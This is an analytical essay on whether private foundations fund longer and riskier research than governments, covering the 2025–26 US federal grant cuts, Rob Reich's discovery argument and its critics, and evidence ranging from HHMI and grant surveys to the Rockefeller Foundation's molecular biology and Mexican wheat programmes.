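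Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl tested this at Harvard Medical School in a 2016 study. They randomly assigned 142 researchers to judge 150 short proposals, and the most novel proposals received lower scores. The reviewers may sometimes have been right, since many new ideas fail. Peer review also has some predictive value. Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 NIH grants and found in 2015 that those with better review scores produced more publications, citations and patents. Their data covered only funded projects, so they could not show what the rejected ones would have achieved.

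DARPA gets around the problem by hiring programme managers for a few years and letting them back projects without a panel's consensus. A manager can fund a risky project, but can also waste a lot of money on a personal enthusiasm.

### The American science cuts of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration tested these protections. From early 2025 it ordered agencies to end grants that it associated with diversity programmes, "gender identity" and other subjects it opposed. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira et al., 2026) counts 2,291 active grants that NIH ended between February and August 2025. These grants had $2.45 billion unspent, or about $1.1 million each. Researchers had already spent slightly more than that on the same projects, and much of the unfinished work may be of little use. The ACLU complaint alleges more than 4,000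 cancelled projects.

In June 2025 a federal judge ruled the cancellations of NIH grants "void and illegal", as Waldman reported in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* (2025). The disputed grants were worth more than $780 million, according to the law firm Feldesman's *U.S. Supreme Court Allows Hundreds of NIH Grant Terminations to Stand* (2025). In August the Supreme Court divided the case by five votes to four. It left in place the ruling against NIH's directives but decided that the judge probably had no power over the grants themselves, according to *NIH Grants Termination* by CSPI, a consumer group whose lawyers worked on the case. Anyone seeking the money would have to start another case in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for payment against the government, as the Harvard health law centre CHLPI (2025) explains.

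Many NIH grantees recovered their funding through a settlement. On 29 December 2025 NIH agreed to put stalled applications through ordinary peer review, and the same day it approved 634 of 674 renewals in two linked cases, as Seger reported in *Legal Actions Yield Positive Results for NIH Grantees* (2026). A week later an appeals court upheld a block on the administration's plan to cap NIH payments towards universities' overheads, such as buildings and administration, at 15%.

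Grant Witness, a project that tracks cancelled awards, put the remaining loss by March 2026 at $518 million for NIH (*NIH Report for Week of Mar 16, 2026*) and $693 million for NSF (*NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026*). The NIH figure is about a fifth of the $2.45 billion that Oliveira et al. counted. The two counts use different methods, but the gap suggests that most of the NIH money was restored.

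In August 2026 an appeals court barred the Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies from freezing grants en masse, but said that agencies could not be forced to pay them out (Guillén, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, 2026). The ACLU's clients allege that NIH has started cancelling grants again and now screens applications for 235 disfavoured terms, including "climate change".

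Congress rejected most of the cuts the administration wanted. It gave NSF $8.75 billion for the 2026 budget year, more than twice the request. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of NIH's institutes, said in Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) that NIH's budget also looked intact on paper. But at one point that year NIH had issued only about 2,300 new grants, roughly half as many as a year earlier.

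This was partly because NIH had begun paying for more of its grants several years in advance. Suppose an agency has $100 million for new five-year grants that cost $500,000 a year each. It can start 200 if it pays one year at a time, but only 40 if it pays for all five years at once. The number of new grants should recover once the agency has paid off its older ones. Until then, paying in advance makes each grant safer but leaves many more scientists without a grant.

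Science funding for 2027 is still undecided. The administration has asked for $3.96 billion for NSF, while the House bill would provide $7 billion and the Senate bill $8.83 billion, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, a campaign group. For NASA's science programmes, the Senate proposes a modest increase and the House a 17% cut, as McKenzie reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026). Temporary funding runs out on 11 December. The administration also plans to close NSF's social science directorate, and researchers have sued to stop the closure.

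### How much foundations replaced

Foundations replaced very little of the lost money. In 2025 the Spencer, Kapor, William T. Grant and Alfred P. Sloan foundations offered emergency grants of up to $25,000 to education researchers who had lost NSF awards. A grant of that size could support a doctoral student for some months but could not pay for a clinical trial. The total that foundations replaced is unknown, because no complete count of such grants seems to exist.

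Foundations' budgets limit how much lost federal research funding they can replace. Foundations and other outside nonprofits gave American universities and research institutes roughly $9.4 billion for research in 2023. Covering the $2.45 billion that NIH withdrew would have taken about a quarter of a year's giving, most of which donors had presumably promised to other projects. The administration wants to cut NSF's budget by $4.8 billion in 2027, and that cut could recur every year. Replacing it permanently would take an endowment of about $96 billion with a 5% annual payout. That is more than a third of the combined holdings of the 115 institutions in Cambridge Associates' survey.

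Foundations also have a reason to hold back, because private money can lead a government to spend less, an effect called crowding out. A foundation that visibly covers a cut may make the next one easier for Congress to accept. That risk is smaller for short-term bridging grants. A laboratory that loses its trained staff cannot simply resume work when a court restores its funding ten months later, so a foundation that paid their salaries in the meantime could have saved a project worth far more than the grant. But in the spring of 2025, no foundation could have known which grants the courts would restore.

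## The argument that foundations can look further ahead

Companies pass over research whose benefits they cannot keep, and elected governments often put off spending whose benefits come only after the next election. This doesn't show that foundations would do better, but Rob Reich of Stanford University has made the fullest case that they could. He set out his discovery argument in a 2013 essay for *Boston Review*, returned to it in *Repugnant to the Whole Idea of Democracy?* (2016), and made it central to his book *Just Giving* (2018).

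Reich began with a complaint by Richard Posner, a federal judge, who called the perpetual foundation "a completely irresponsible institution, answerable to nobody". The public also helps pay for it, since tax relief for charitable giving of all kinds cost the US Treasury an estimated $53.7 billion in 2011. Reich accepted Posner's description and asked whether anything could justify such an institution in a democracy. He argued that its lack of accountability could be useful.

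### The premises

The argument has six steps:

1. Nobody knows in advance which policies will work. Citizens may agree that they want better schools without knowing whether preschool, a new funding system or online teaching would help most.
2. Companies answer to customers and investors, who want results, so companies have little reason to run long and risky experiments in public policy.
3. Elected officials answer to voters, who dislike waste, and any real experiment may fail.
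4. Foundations answer to neither group and can last for decades.
5. Foundations can therefore fund long, risky experiments that companies and officials would avoid. Since donors have different ideas, they will probably try different things.
6. A foundation offers its successes to the public. Governments can adopt them, and take over the cost and control, or refuse them.

The last step makes the argument democratic. In a later essay for Stanford Social Innovation Review, Reich wrote that a privately funded project "auditions" for a place in the public budget. His main example was Andrew Carnegie, who paid for library buildings on condition that towns contributed their own money each year. The towns kept paying after Carnegie's programme ended.

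The argument applies only to large foundations. Those with less than $1 million in assets rarely have paid staff and almost never give away more than $50,000 a year, so Reich would set a minimum size of perhaps $10 million or $50 million.

Reich pairs the discovery argument with a "pluralism argument". Politicians tend to fund what most voters want, and foundations can pay for some of what this leaves out, such as experimental art. He considers this the weaker argument because ordinary people giving to charities of their choice could supply much of the same variety, and because foundations' choices reflect the tastes of the rich.

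### What an experiment can settle

Few would dispute that policymakers often don't know what works. But Reich assumes that a democracy has already agreed on its aims and only needs to find the means. A 20-year trial could show whether smaller classes raise pupils' later earnings, but a town would still have to decide how much those earnings matter compared with music lessons.

The education historian Diane Ravitch objected to the school reforms that the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations were promoting. Reich, replying to critics in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, wondered whether she would have minded if they had promoted reforms she liked. His doubt may have been justified, but experiments can't settle disagreements about what schools are for.

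Some dangers do not allow experiments. A foundation can pay historians and engineers to study how a nuclear war might start by accident, but nobody can run repeated trials to measure how often one would. The foundation may never learn whether its grants worked, so it will have no proven policy to offer a government.

Investors waited years for profits at Amazon and Moderna, so Reich is not entirely right that companies must show quarterly results. His premise about companies still holds for social policy, mainly because the benefits go to others. A company would refuse to pay for a long trial of preschool, for example, because it could not charge the school districts that copied the result.

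Reich concedes that governments experiment too. They fund basic research, and American states can try out different laws. But he argues that voters may punish an official at the next election for spending public money on a scheme that fails. That risk is serious for a governor with a flagship programme but much smaller for a research agency with thousands of grants, where nobody outside the field notices most of the failures.

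### Kramer on reputation

Larry Kramer, then the new president of the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large California grantmaker, disputed the claim that foundations answer to nobody. In *Money, Power, and Constraint*, published in Boston Review, he compared them with federal judges such as Richard Posner, who do not face voters but still care about their reputations and fear a backlash from Congress. Kramer thought foundations were more exposed than courts, because Congress can rewrite the laws that govern them and no constitutional doctrine protects them. He noted that critics often accuse foundations of being too cautious about politically sensitive subjects.

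Reich agreed that reputation could hold a foundation to account, but he did not welcome this influence. He called an established reputation a "millstone" that could lead a foundation's current leaders to avoid risk and chase public approval.

If Kramer described foundations correctly, they are less free than the discovery argument assumes, and the tiptoeing he mentioned is the timidity that Reich feared. Concern for their reputation probably also deters foundations most from the experiments that the argument most needs them to fund. A trial of supervised drug use, for example, puts a foundation's reputation at more risk than a trial of new seeds, and officials avoid the drug trial for the same reason.

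Reich's remedies could add to the pressure. He suggested in Stanford Social Innovation Review that foundations publish statements of their long-term impact and let other foundation leaders or grant recipients review their strategies. He had in mind university professors, who are protected by tenure but still have reviewers to sort their better work from their worse. But expert reviewers can mark down novel ideas, as they did at Harvard Medical School, and a panel of foundation presidents might do the same.

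Grant recipients would also make poor critics, because they hope for another grant. Reich jokes that people who join a foundation become, overnight, the cleverest and best-looking people in any room. A foundation that hears so little honest criticism will be slow to learn which of its experiments have failed.

### Freedom to be patient, and reasons to be

Even if foundations were as free from voters and customers as Reich assumes, that freedom would let them wait 20 years for a result but give them no incentive to do so. A board that prefers safe one-year projects can fund them indefinitely and keep its tax advantages.

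In *Further Reflections and Reactions on Foundation Payout Rates*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article written during the COVID-19 pandemic, Kramer later pointed out that people are naturally biased towards the present, which is a reason to expect foundations to be impatient. A foundation that spends more today gets the benefit now, while unknown people lose out later. He wanted boards to presume against overspending, as a form of self-discipline.

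Reich thought boards were already too cautious. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Foundations Are Risk Averse When It Comes to Spending*, he noted that the median foundation paid out 5.8% of its assets in 2007–2009 and that few paid out more than 10% in any year. Kramer replied that a Council of Michigan Foundations study of endowments had found that payout rates varied widely.

The debate over how fast foundations should spend has little to do with how far ahead they plan the work they fund. A foundation can preserve its endowment for a century, which gives later boards more choices, while making only one-year grants. Another can close after ten years, having paid a university in advance for a 30-year study.

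The motive for patience has to come from elsewhere, such as a donor's convictions or a staff that has spent years on one problem. Reich's examples are the Gates Foundation's work on medicines for poor people and the Hewlett Foundation's on climate change. Such commitments vary widely between foundations, and a new president can drop them.

### Offering results to impatient governments

In Reich's argument, officials are too impatient to run a long experiment, but the same officials decide whether to adopt its results. This arrangement works when finding out what to do is slow but doing it brings results quickly. If a foundation spends 15 years developing a reading programme that helps children within a year, a mayor can adopt it and take the credit before the next election.

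The argument works less well when a policy takes decades to produce benefits. A foundation might prove that a levee would repay its cost, but a governor facing re-election could still prefer not to build it. Good evidence would help, as it did with pension reform, but it would not make the levee popular.

The successes Reich lists mostly avoid this difficulty. Besides Carnegie's libraries, they include Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for university, and the 911 emergency telephone system. People could use all of them soon after governments adopted them. They are good evidence that governments take over what foundations begin, but they provide little evidence about whether foundations look further ahead than anyone else.

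### Saunders-Hastings on public discovery grants

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings agreed that democracies need discovery but asked why they should rely on the rich for it. In Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, she proposed reducing or ending the tax incentives for creating foundations and spending the resulting revenue on a public contest. Anyone could enter a proposal, and a jury or a lottery would choose the winners, who might each receive $10 million or $50 million.

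Reich replied that this seemed no different from what the National Science Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities already do. But those agencies differ in relying on expert reviewers, who can favour safe projects. A lottery would give strange proposals the same chance as familiar ones, although it would give hopeless proposals that chance too.

His argument about political pressure was stronger. He cited the outcry over public support for Andres Serrano's photograph *Piss Christ*, and a Senate vote to end nearly all of NSF's funding for political science. The cancellation of thousands of federal research grants in 2025 is a far larger example. A jury or lottery would keep politicians out of individual decisions, but Congress could still abolish the whole contest.

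Reich also argued that foundations do this work at a lower public cost, because most of their money is private. At the 39% tax rate he used to illustrate the charitable deduction, a fully deductible $50 million gift costs the donor $30.5 million and the Treasury $19.5 million. A public award of the same size would cost the Treasury the full $50 million.

The comparison changes if the tax break ends, as Saunders-Hastings suggested it might. A donor who was willing to part with $30.5 million might still give that much, and the Treasury would have $19.5 million to award, so total spending would stay at $50 million, with about two-fifths of it under public control. If the donor gave nothing, only the $19.5 million would remain. Reich's claim about cost therefore depends on how much tax relief increases giving, which he had called an open question. Saunders-Hastings accepted that if giving fell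 sharply, the public would have to decide how to make up the loss.

### Beerbohm on perpetuity

A foundation can look further ahead without lasting forever. Eric Beerbohm, another political theorist, made this point in Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines*. He accepted that foundations should outlast election and business cycles, and perhaps their founders, but about 90% of American foundations have no closing date at all. Beerbohm thought a fixed lifespan could help a foundation stick to its principles, and he suggested special incentives for those that plan to close. He also worried that a foundation that provided a public service indefinitely might displace the government's own provision.

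Reich largely shares these doubts. In his 2013 essay, he listed permission to exist in perpetuity among the features that suit foundations to long experiments. But in his reply to Kramer, he favoured foundations that plan to spend everything and close, partly because their leaders have less reason to protect an institution's name. He later wrote that he was "particularly skeptical" that anyone could defend perpetuity. He considers a limit of 100 years, which John D. Rockefeller's advisers offered Congress in 1911, more than enough, though he admits that no principle fixes the number.

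Most experiments take less than a century. The publicly funded trial of early prostate cancer treatment took 18 years, and a foundation with a planned life of 40 years could have paid for it. A foundation with five years left could support an 18-year trial only by paying in advance or finding another funder to take over. A perpetual foundation doesn't have this problem, and one with a fixed end date can avoid it by planning ahead.

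### What one generation owes the next

Reich makes a separate argument based on justice between generations. He developed it with the political theorist Chiara Cordelli in a chapter of *Institutions for Future Generations* (González-Ricoy and Gosseries, 2016), and *Just Giving* has a chapter on the same theme. Lechterman (2023) explains in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* that Cordelli and Reich start from the philosopher John Rawls's "just savings principle", which requires each generation to save enough for the next to maintain just institutions. The principle does not require endless growth, or that people today impoverish themselves for a future utopia.

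Cordelli and Reich name three things that a society must keep investing in and that public administration cannot supply alone. The first is social capital, the trust and habits of cooperation that people build in clubs, churches and charities. These groups need to stay independent of the state, so the state should not be their only source of money. The second is preparation for unlikely catastrophes. The third is social innovation, and the case for it includes much of the discovery argument. Pue (2019) writes in *Foundations as Purveyors of Intergenerational Justice?* that Reich particularly wants foundations to fund research on existential risks, or threats to the survival of society, because others are likely to neglect it.

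This argument supports some work that the discovery argument supports less well. A foundation that studies asteroid impacts needs only to leave later generations better protected, whether or not it hands a proven policy to a government. Reich would give tax incentives to such giving only up to the amount needed to preserve social capital and guard against disaster. Pue notes that Reich does not explain how anyone would determine that amount.

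A duty to save does not determine who should hold the savings. Cordelli and Reich's chapter appears alongside chapters on an ombudsman for future generations, a world climate bank and a randomly selected legislative chamber. Pue thinks government-funded foundations could do part of the job. The nonprofit staff she interviewed did not find money from one such foundation, the Ontario Trillium Foundation, more restrictive than other grants.

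It is also unclear why the dead should direct the living. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and Lechterman gives examples that support this view. In one, an Englishman named Thomas Betton, who died in 1723, left half the income from his estate "forever to the redemption of British slaves in Turkey or Barbary". That slave trade disappeared in the 1830s, but the will still reserved the money for that purpose.

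Lechterman thinks endowments leave later generations in control of their own affairs, because living people can give their own money to other causes and pass laws that override old trusts. But he worries that donors are bad at predicting what people will need long after the donors have died. He would allow perpetual trusts if officials regularly reviewed them and changed those that had become obsolete. He opposes a fixed time limit because some projects take many decades to show results, so he is more favorable to perpetual trusts than Reich is.

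### Two imaginary funders

Imagine two funders that spend about the same amount each year. One is a private foundation with a permanent endowment of $1 billion, whose board chooses new priorities and reconsiders all its existing projects every five years. The other is a public research fund with a guaranteed budget of $50 million a year for 30 years, run by trustees whom ministers cannot dismiss.

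The foundation is rich, permanent and answerable to nobody, which is everything the discovery argument requires. Yet it would struggle to complete a 15-year study. A study that began just after one review would have to survive two more, so if each review gave it an even chance, it would have a one-in-four chance of finishing. Kramer himself thought that a foundation leader needs ten years to get anything done, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Departing Chief of One of America’s Biggest Foundations Talks Inequality* (2023) reported.

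The public fund would do better unless politicians were quite likely to break their promise. Its chance of completing a 15-year study would fall to one in four only if the risk of abolition were about 9% every year. On these assumptions, Reich's reasoning supports the public fund.

Guaranteed public funding is less secure in practice than in theory. Congress, for example, diverted some of Project BioShield's ten-year budget. A legislature can also stop every project in a public fund at once, while a hundred separate foundations are unlikely to all stop theirs together. A single fund with one set of trustees would also lack the variety that Reich values, although a government could create several funds.

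The foundation could fix its problem more easily. Changing priorities is not a fault in itself, and Pue draws the lesson from Reich's book that foundations should adapt to new needs instead of preserving a founder's legacy. The board could choose new subjects for new grants every five years and keep paying existing grants until they finished. If it wrote 15-year commitments into its grants, the foundation would be about as patient as the public fund. The discovery argument supports either funder when its leaders cannot easily break its commitments, but it does not favor a foundation just for being permanent.

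### Whether foundations do this work

Reich offered the discovery argument as a standard for judging foundations and did not claim they met it. Many people who knew foundations well thought they fell short. Edwin Embree, a foundation leader, complained in *Harper's Magazine* in 1949 of "an ominous absence of that social pioneering" he expected from them. Waldemar Nielsen, who wrote several books on foundations, thought they were more often on the "trailing edge" of change. Gara LaMarche, who spent more than 15 years at two of the largest foundations, thought establishment figures too often dominated foundations' boards and senior staff. Pearson (2019), in *Book Review*, was more hopeful about Canadian foundations and named several that she believed took the long view, but did not examine their grants.

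In Boston Review in 2013, Reich asked whether foundations were really running bold policy experiments with the future in mind, and whether they did enough to justify their public subsidy. He answered, "I don't know." He was less tentative in a later essay for Stanford Social Innovation Review, where he wrote that foundations were "certainly underperforming" by his standards. He cited a review of foundation activity which suggested that only a small fraction of grantmaking counted as bold investment in social change, but added that a rigorous assessment was beyond the scope of his argument.

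## Do foundations fund longer and riskier research?

Reich's argument depends on foundations taking long-term risks, but he left open whether they do. If they do, they should make longer grants than other funders, tolerate more failures, choose newer or more neglected subjects, and stay with a field for decades. Researchers can measure these things, but no study covers all of them, and the best evidence on failure comes from an organisation that is not legally a foundation.

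### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American research organisation with a large endowment, employs leading biomedical scientists. They stay in their university laboratories while the institute pays their salaries and much of the cost of their research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared these scientists with others who depended on NIH grants.

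In the 1990s HHMI appointed scientists for five years without holding them to a research plan, and usually renewed the appointment at least once. Scientists it dropped still got about two years of reduced funding. An NIH grant normally paid for one specified project for three to five years, and a scientist with little to show at the end had a poor chance of renewal. Gustavo Manso, one of the three economists, had used a mathematical model to work out why such terms should matter. Researchers have a reason to explore if they can fail early and still be rewarded for later success, but they do best to stick to familiar methods if they will lose everything after an early failure.

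HHMI picks people who are already doing well, so comparing them with the average NIH grantee would not isolate the effect of HHMI's funding. The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career awards but did not join HHMI. They estimated each scientist's chance of being appointed from their record up to that point, and gave more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled the appointees. They then compared how much each group's output changed afterwards, which removes any fixed difference in ability.

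HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by about 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by about 96%. HHMI scientists also published about 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited earlier paper, after adjusting for age. The subject keywords on their papers suggest they moved further from their old topics than the comparison group did.

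The economists took the extra flops as a sign of bolder research, since scientists who were only getting better should have had fewer. But flops rose by about as much as total output, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The share that became major successes rose by roughly 40%. These ratios are rough because they combine separate estimates, but they suggest that HHMI's scientists took better risks without necessarily taking more.

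The terms of the appointment may not explain all of the gain. HHMI's judges probably knew things about the candidates that do not show up in publication records. An appointment also brings prestige and money. HHMI promised the 26 investigators it chose in 2024 about $11 million each over seven years, and few foundations could offer even one scientist that much.

A government could copy HHMI's terms, and NIH has done so on a small scale. Since 2004 its Pioneer Award has given selected scientists five years of funding for a bold idea, without asking for a detailed experimental plan. The HHMI study is therefore better evidence about how to design grants than about who should fund them.

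Most public research money still comes with stricter terms. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Reinhilde Veugelers and colleagues, which found that the European Research Council, a large public funder of basic science, penalised high-risk research when choosing whom to support. But removing competition for grants does not reliably produce bolder work. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) describes a Japanese study with mixed results, in which papers from competitive grants seemed more novel than papers from block funding, which institutions receive without competing.

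In Hear This Idea's *Tom Kalil on Institutions for Innovation (with Matt Clancy)*, Kalil, a former White House science official, recalled a survey by Fast Grants, a private programme for COVID-19 research. About 78% of the researchers said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend the same amount of money however they liked. A foundation could test that claim cheaply by loosening the conditions on grants it already makes.

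### How long ordinary grants last

Few grants are both long and flexible. *New Attitudes, Old Practices* (Buteau, Marotta and colleagues, 2020) uses surveys by the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), a research group, of organisations funded by its clients. In the decade before the pandemic, 57% of grants ran for at least two years, 21% were unrestricted, meaning the recipient could decide how to spend them, and 12.4% were both. If foundations had decided on length and flexibility independently, about 12% of grants would have been both.

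The researchers also surveyed 168 foundation chief executives, most of whom wanted to give more of these grants. They found no major barrier to doing so, and concluded that most leaders either thought such grants did not suit their approach or had not made them a priority. This is what one would expect, since foundations are free to be patient but face no penalty if they aren't.

Multi-year grants can also be short. They make up the majority of the portfolio at the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, one of the largest American health funders, but their median length is two years and the foundation's goal is three, according to *Flexible, Reliable Funding* by Grantmakers for Effective Organizations (GEO), an association of funders. A standard NIH project grant is usually longer, at three to five years.

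Grantmaking has become more flexible since the pandemic. In GEO's 2025 survey, 87% of grantmakers made at least some multi-year grants, up from 79% in 2017, and the median share of the budget going to unrestricted grants rose from 20% to 38%. The first figure can make multi-year funding look more common than it is, because it counts a foundation with a single two-year grant the same as one that makes only multi-year grants.

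Foundations responded to the federal cuts of 2025 more often by making emergency grants than by increasing multi-year funding. *A Sector in Crisis* (Buteau, Smith Arrillaga and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% had made emergency grants by that autumn, while 42% had given more unrestricted grants and 28% more multi-year ones. A foundation leader quoted in slides on the National Academies website complained that institutional philanthropy "has never been the boldest of players" and was retreating towards uncontroversial work.

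These surveys mainly describe charities such as food banks, and the 2026 survey of nonprofits left out universities. Grants to laboratories may be longer. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for foundation grants to scientists, even though admirers often praise foundations for their patience.

### Which fields donors choose

A funder could also contribute by choosing neglected subjects, even with short grants. In *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, Murray (2013) sorted individual gifts of more than $10 million by field and compared them with federal research funding for universities.

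| Field | Federal funding, 2008 | Large gifts, 2005–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 35% | 57% |
| Life sciences | 26% | 15% |
| Engineering | 15% | 12% |
| Physical sciences, mathematics and computing | 14% | 4% |
| Energy and environment | 6% | 4% |
| Social science | 5% | 8% |

Murray counted medicine, engineering and energy as "translational" fields, which turn knowledge into something useful, and the rest as fundamental. Translational fields received 73% of the gifts and 56% of the federal money. Donors added to the best-funded field instead of filling gaps in physics or chemistry. Of the ten foundations that gave most to the top 50 research universities, Murray classed seven as mainly translational.

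That is evidence against the hope that philanthropy will make up for companies' neglect of basic research. It is weaker evidence about risk, because translational projects, such as developing a malaria vaccine, can also be long and uncertain. Grouping grants by broad field also hides neglected subjects. The Gates Foundation transformed spending on malaria, which had received little from governments, but its grants would appear only as more money for medicine.

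Donors sometimes pay for research that governments avoid. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his former colleague Nathan Myhrvold gave more than $30 million for a telescope array to search for signals from other civilisations, a project that had always had difficulty keeping government support. After the Bush administration restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001, private donors gave Harvard scientists over $40 million to continue the work. Murray treats such cases as exceptions. Her data are now fifteen years old, and because they cover only the largest gifts, they cannot show whether smaller donors take more risks.

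### Loyal and local donors

*Mapping philanthropic support of science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2024) covers 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, to universities and other institutions involved in science. The data come from the electronic tax returns of American nonprofits for 2010 to 2019. The grants averaged about $225,000, but 200 funders supplied 66% of the money. Only 30% to 40% of what universities received was specifically for research, so many of these grants paid for buildings, scholarships or general running costs.

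Donors in this dataset were loyal. About 69% of funding relationships continued the next year, and a relationship that had already lasted seven years had a nearly 90% chance of lasting an eighth. The researchers made the same calculation for the National Science Foundation:

| Relationships that continued after | Philanthropic funders | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 68% | 78% |
| 2 years | 60% | 61% |
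| 9 years | 40% | 32% |

This is the best statistical evidence that private funders stay longer than a public agency, though the difference after nine years is modest. It also tracks funding to institutions rather than projects, so a foundation that pays Harvard every year for nine years might be supporting one laboratory throughout or nine unrelated ones. Some of the apparent renewals may be instalments of a single grant.

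Shekhtman and colleagues point out that steady funding can let scientists take on hard problems but may equally be inertia. The median grant did not grow, even after seven years, so inflation slowly reduced its value. The smallest funders were the most consistent. More than half of those that supported only one scientific institution gave to it every year, which seems more like alumni giving out of gratitude than a plan for research.

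Donors also gave close to home. About 35% of grants and 49% of the money stayed in the donor's own state, when a model that ignored geography would predict about 5%. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reported lower shares for research grants alone, at 24% of grants and 35% of the money. *Philanthropy in art* (Shekhtman and Barabási, 2023) found that arts donors keep 60% of their grants in-state, a larger share than science donors do. Even 27 large foundations with a declared mission to advance research gave an average of 30% of their funds locally. The most promising high-risk research is unlikely to be in a funder's own state that often.

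Reich expects donors to try different things because they have different ideas. The tax data provide little support for this. Two funders that supported the same recipient were far more likely than chance to have another recipient in common, and in 2019 two-fifths of the foundations that gave to MIT also gave to Harvard. Two donors to the same university may still fund very different research, but scientists at less famous institutions gain little from that variety.

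### Warren Weaver and molecular biology

Averages can hide the few programmes that matter most, and admirers of foundations usually cite a few such programmes as evidence. In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation put Warren Weaver, a mathematician, in charge of its natural science division. Weaver thought that the tools of physics and chemistry could transform biology. By 1959 the foundation had spent about $25 million on that idea in the United States, according to the historian Lily Kay. Weaver named the field "molecular biology" in the foundation's 1938 annual report.

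Weaver and a few colleagues visited laboratories, questioned people and chose whom to back, without a vote by a panel of scientists. Many grants were modest and ran for only a few years, but the foundation renewed them repeatedly. It paid for equipment that few biologists had, such as ultracentrifuges, which separate large molecules by spinning them at very high speed. Weaver encouraged Linus Pauling, a chemist known for his work on crystals and chemical bonds, to study proteins. In 1951 Pauling's group described the alpha helix, one of the basic shapes that proteins take.

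Max Perutz's work shows how long results could take. In 1939 the Rockefeller Foundation began paying the young Austrian chemist to study haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, at Cambridge. Britain's Medical Research Council took over most of the cost in 1947. Perutz published the molecule's structure in 1960, 21 years after the foundation began funding him, and shared a Nobel Prize in 1962.

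Kay counted 18 scientists who won Nobel Prizes for research on the molecular biology of the gene in the 12 years after the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953. The foundation had fully or partly supported 17 of them. Its grants also funded more work that would otherwise have gone unfunded than similar grants would today, because the American government paid for very little university biology before the Second World War.

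Historians have been less admiring of the programme's aims and judgement. Kay argued that it grew out of the foundation's hope of using science to manage human behaviour, at a time when eugenics was respectable. She also argued that it drew biologists towards expensive machines and a fixation on proteins, which many biologists wrongly believed genes were made of. Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that Weaver was better at moving equipment from physics into biology than at recognising new biological ideas. The foundation turned down a plan by Joseph Needham and other Cambridge biologists for an institute that would have pursued some of those ideas.

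Some of the foundation's risky grants failed outright. For several years it supported Dorothy Wrinch, a mathematician who believed that proteins were cage-like structures. Pauling and others attacked the theory in 1939, and most chemists soon abandoned it. According to the discovery argument, foundations should accept failures of this kind.

### Wheat and maize in Mexico

The Rockefeller Foundation's crop programme began with a suggestion from Henry Wallace, the American vice-president and a former maize breeder. In 1941 the foundation sent three agricultural scientists to tour Mexico, and in 1943 it opened a research office with the Mexican agriculture ministry. American scientists ran the office and trained young Mexicans to replace them.

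Norman Borlaug, who joined in 1944, set out to breed wheat that could resist stem rust, a fungus that was ruining harvests. He wanted to halve the time needed to breed a new variety by growing a summer crop in the central highlands and a winter crop in Sonora, in the far north-west. His director, George Harrar, objected to the extra work in Sonora, and the textbook view was that seed needed a rest between plantings. Harrar gave way only after Borlaug threatened to resign. Unexpectedly, wheat that survived in both places could also grow in many other countries.

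By 1956 Mexico no longer needed to import wheat. Average yields rose from about three-quarters of a tonne per hectare in the 1940s to about three tonnes in 1970. The foundation closed its office at the start of the 1960s, after about 18 years, and a Mexican national institute took over the work. India began importing large amounts of Mexican seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

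The economist Nicolás Ardito-Barletta estimated that between 1943 and 1963 Mexican wheat research earned a return of about 90% a year and maize research about 35%. These are the interest rates at which the benefits would only just have covered the costs, and few investments do as well. It is debatable how much credit the research deserves, because farmers were also using more fertiliser and the Mexican government was spending heavily on irrigation.

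Carl Sauer, a geographer at Berkeley, warned the foundation in 1941, before it started, that American breeders could displace Mexico's native crops and the farming built around them. Later critics concentrated on who gained. In the 1970s, Cynthia Hewitt de Alcántara showed that the new wheat mostly benefited large, irrigated farms in the north-west. Most poor farmers grew maize on rain-fed plots and saved their own seed. Few adopted the breeders' hybrid maize, which needed fresh seed every year. By the early 1970s Mexico was importing grain again.

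The programme is a better example of long-term funding than of risky research. American public colleges and the US agriculture department had been breeding crops for decades, and the foundation hired its experts from them. The foundation's contribution was to pay for such work in another country for nearly 20 years, which American voters would have had little reason to support in 1943.

### Counting the failures

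Both Rockefeller programmes are famous because they worked, so drawing conclusions from them invites survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded. Without a count of the failures, success stories cannot prove the "long-proven role" in leading science that *Why Philanthropy Is America’s Unique Research Advantage*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes to philanthropy.

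Suppose a successful programme produces benefits worth 100 times its cost and a failed one produces nothing. If one programme in 50 succeeds, foundations create $2 of benefit for every dollar they spend. If one in 200 succeeds, they create only 50 cents and would do better to hand out the money. Historians could write equally admiring books about the successes in either case, so such books can't show whether the spending was worthwhile. A long list of failures wouldn't show that foundations had done badly either, because even with a 98% failure rate the benefits can be twice the spending.

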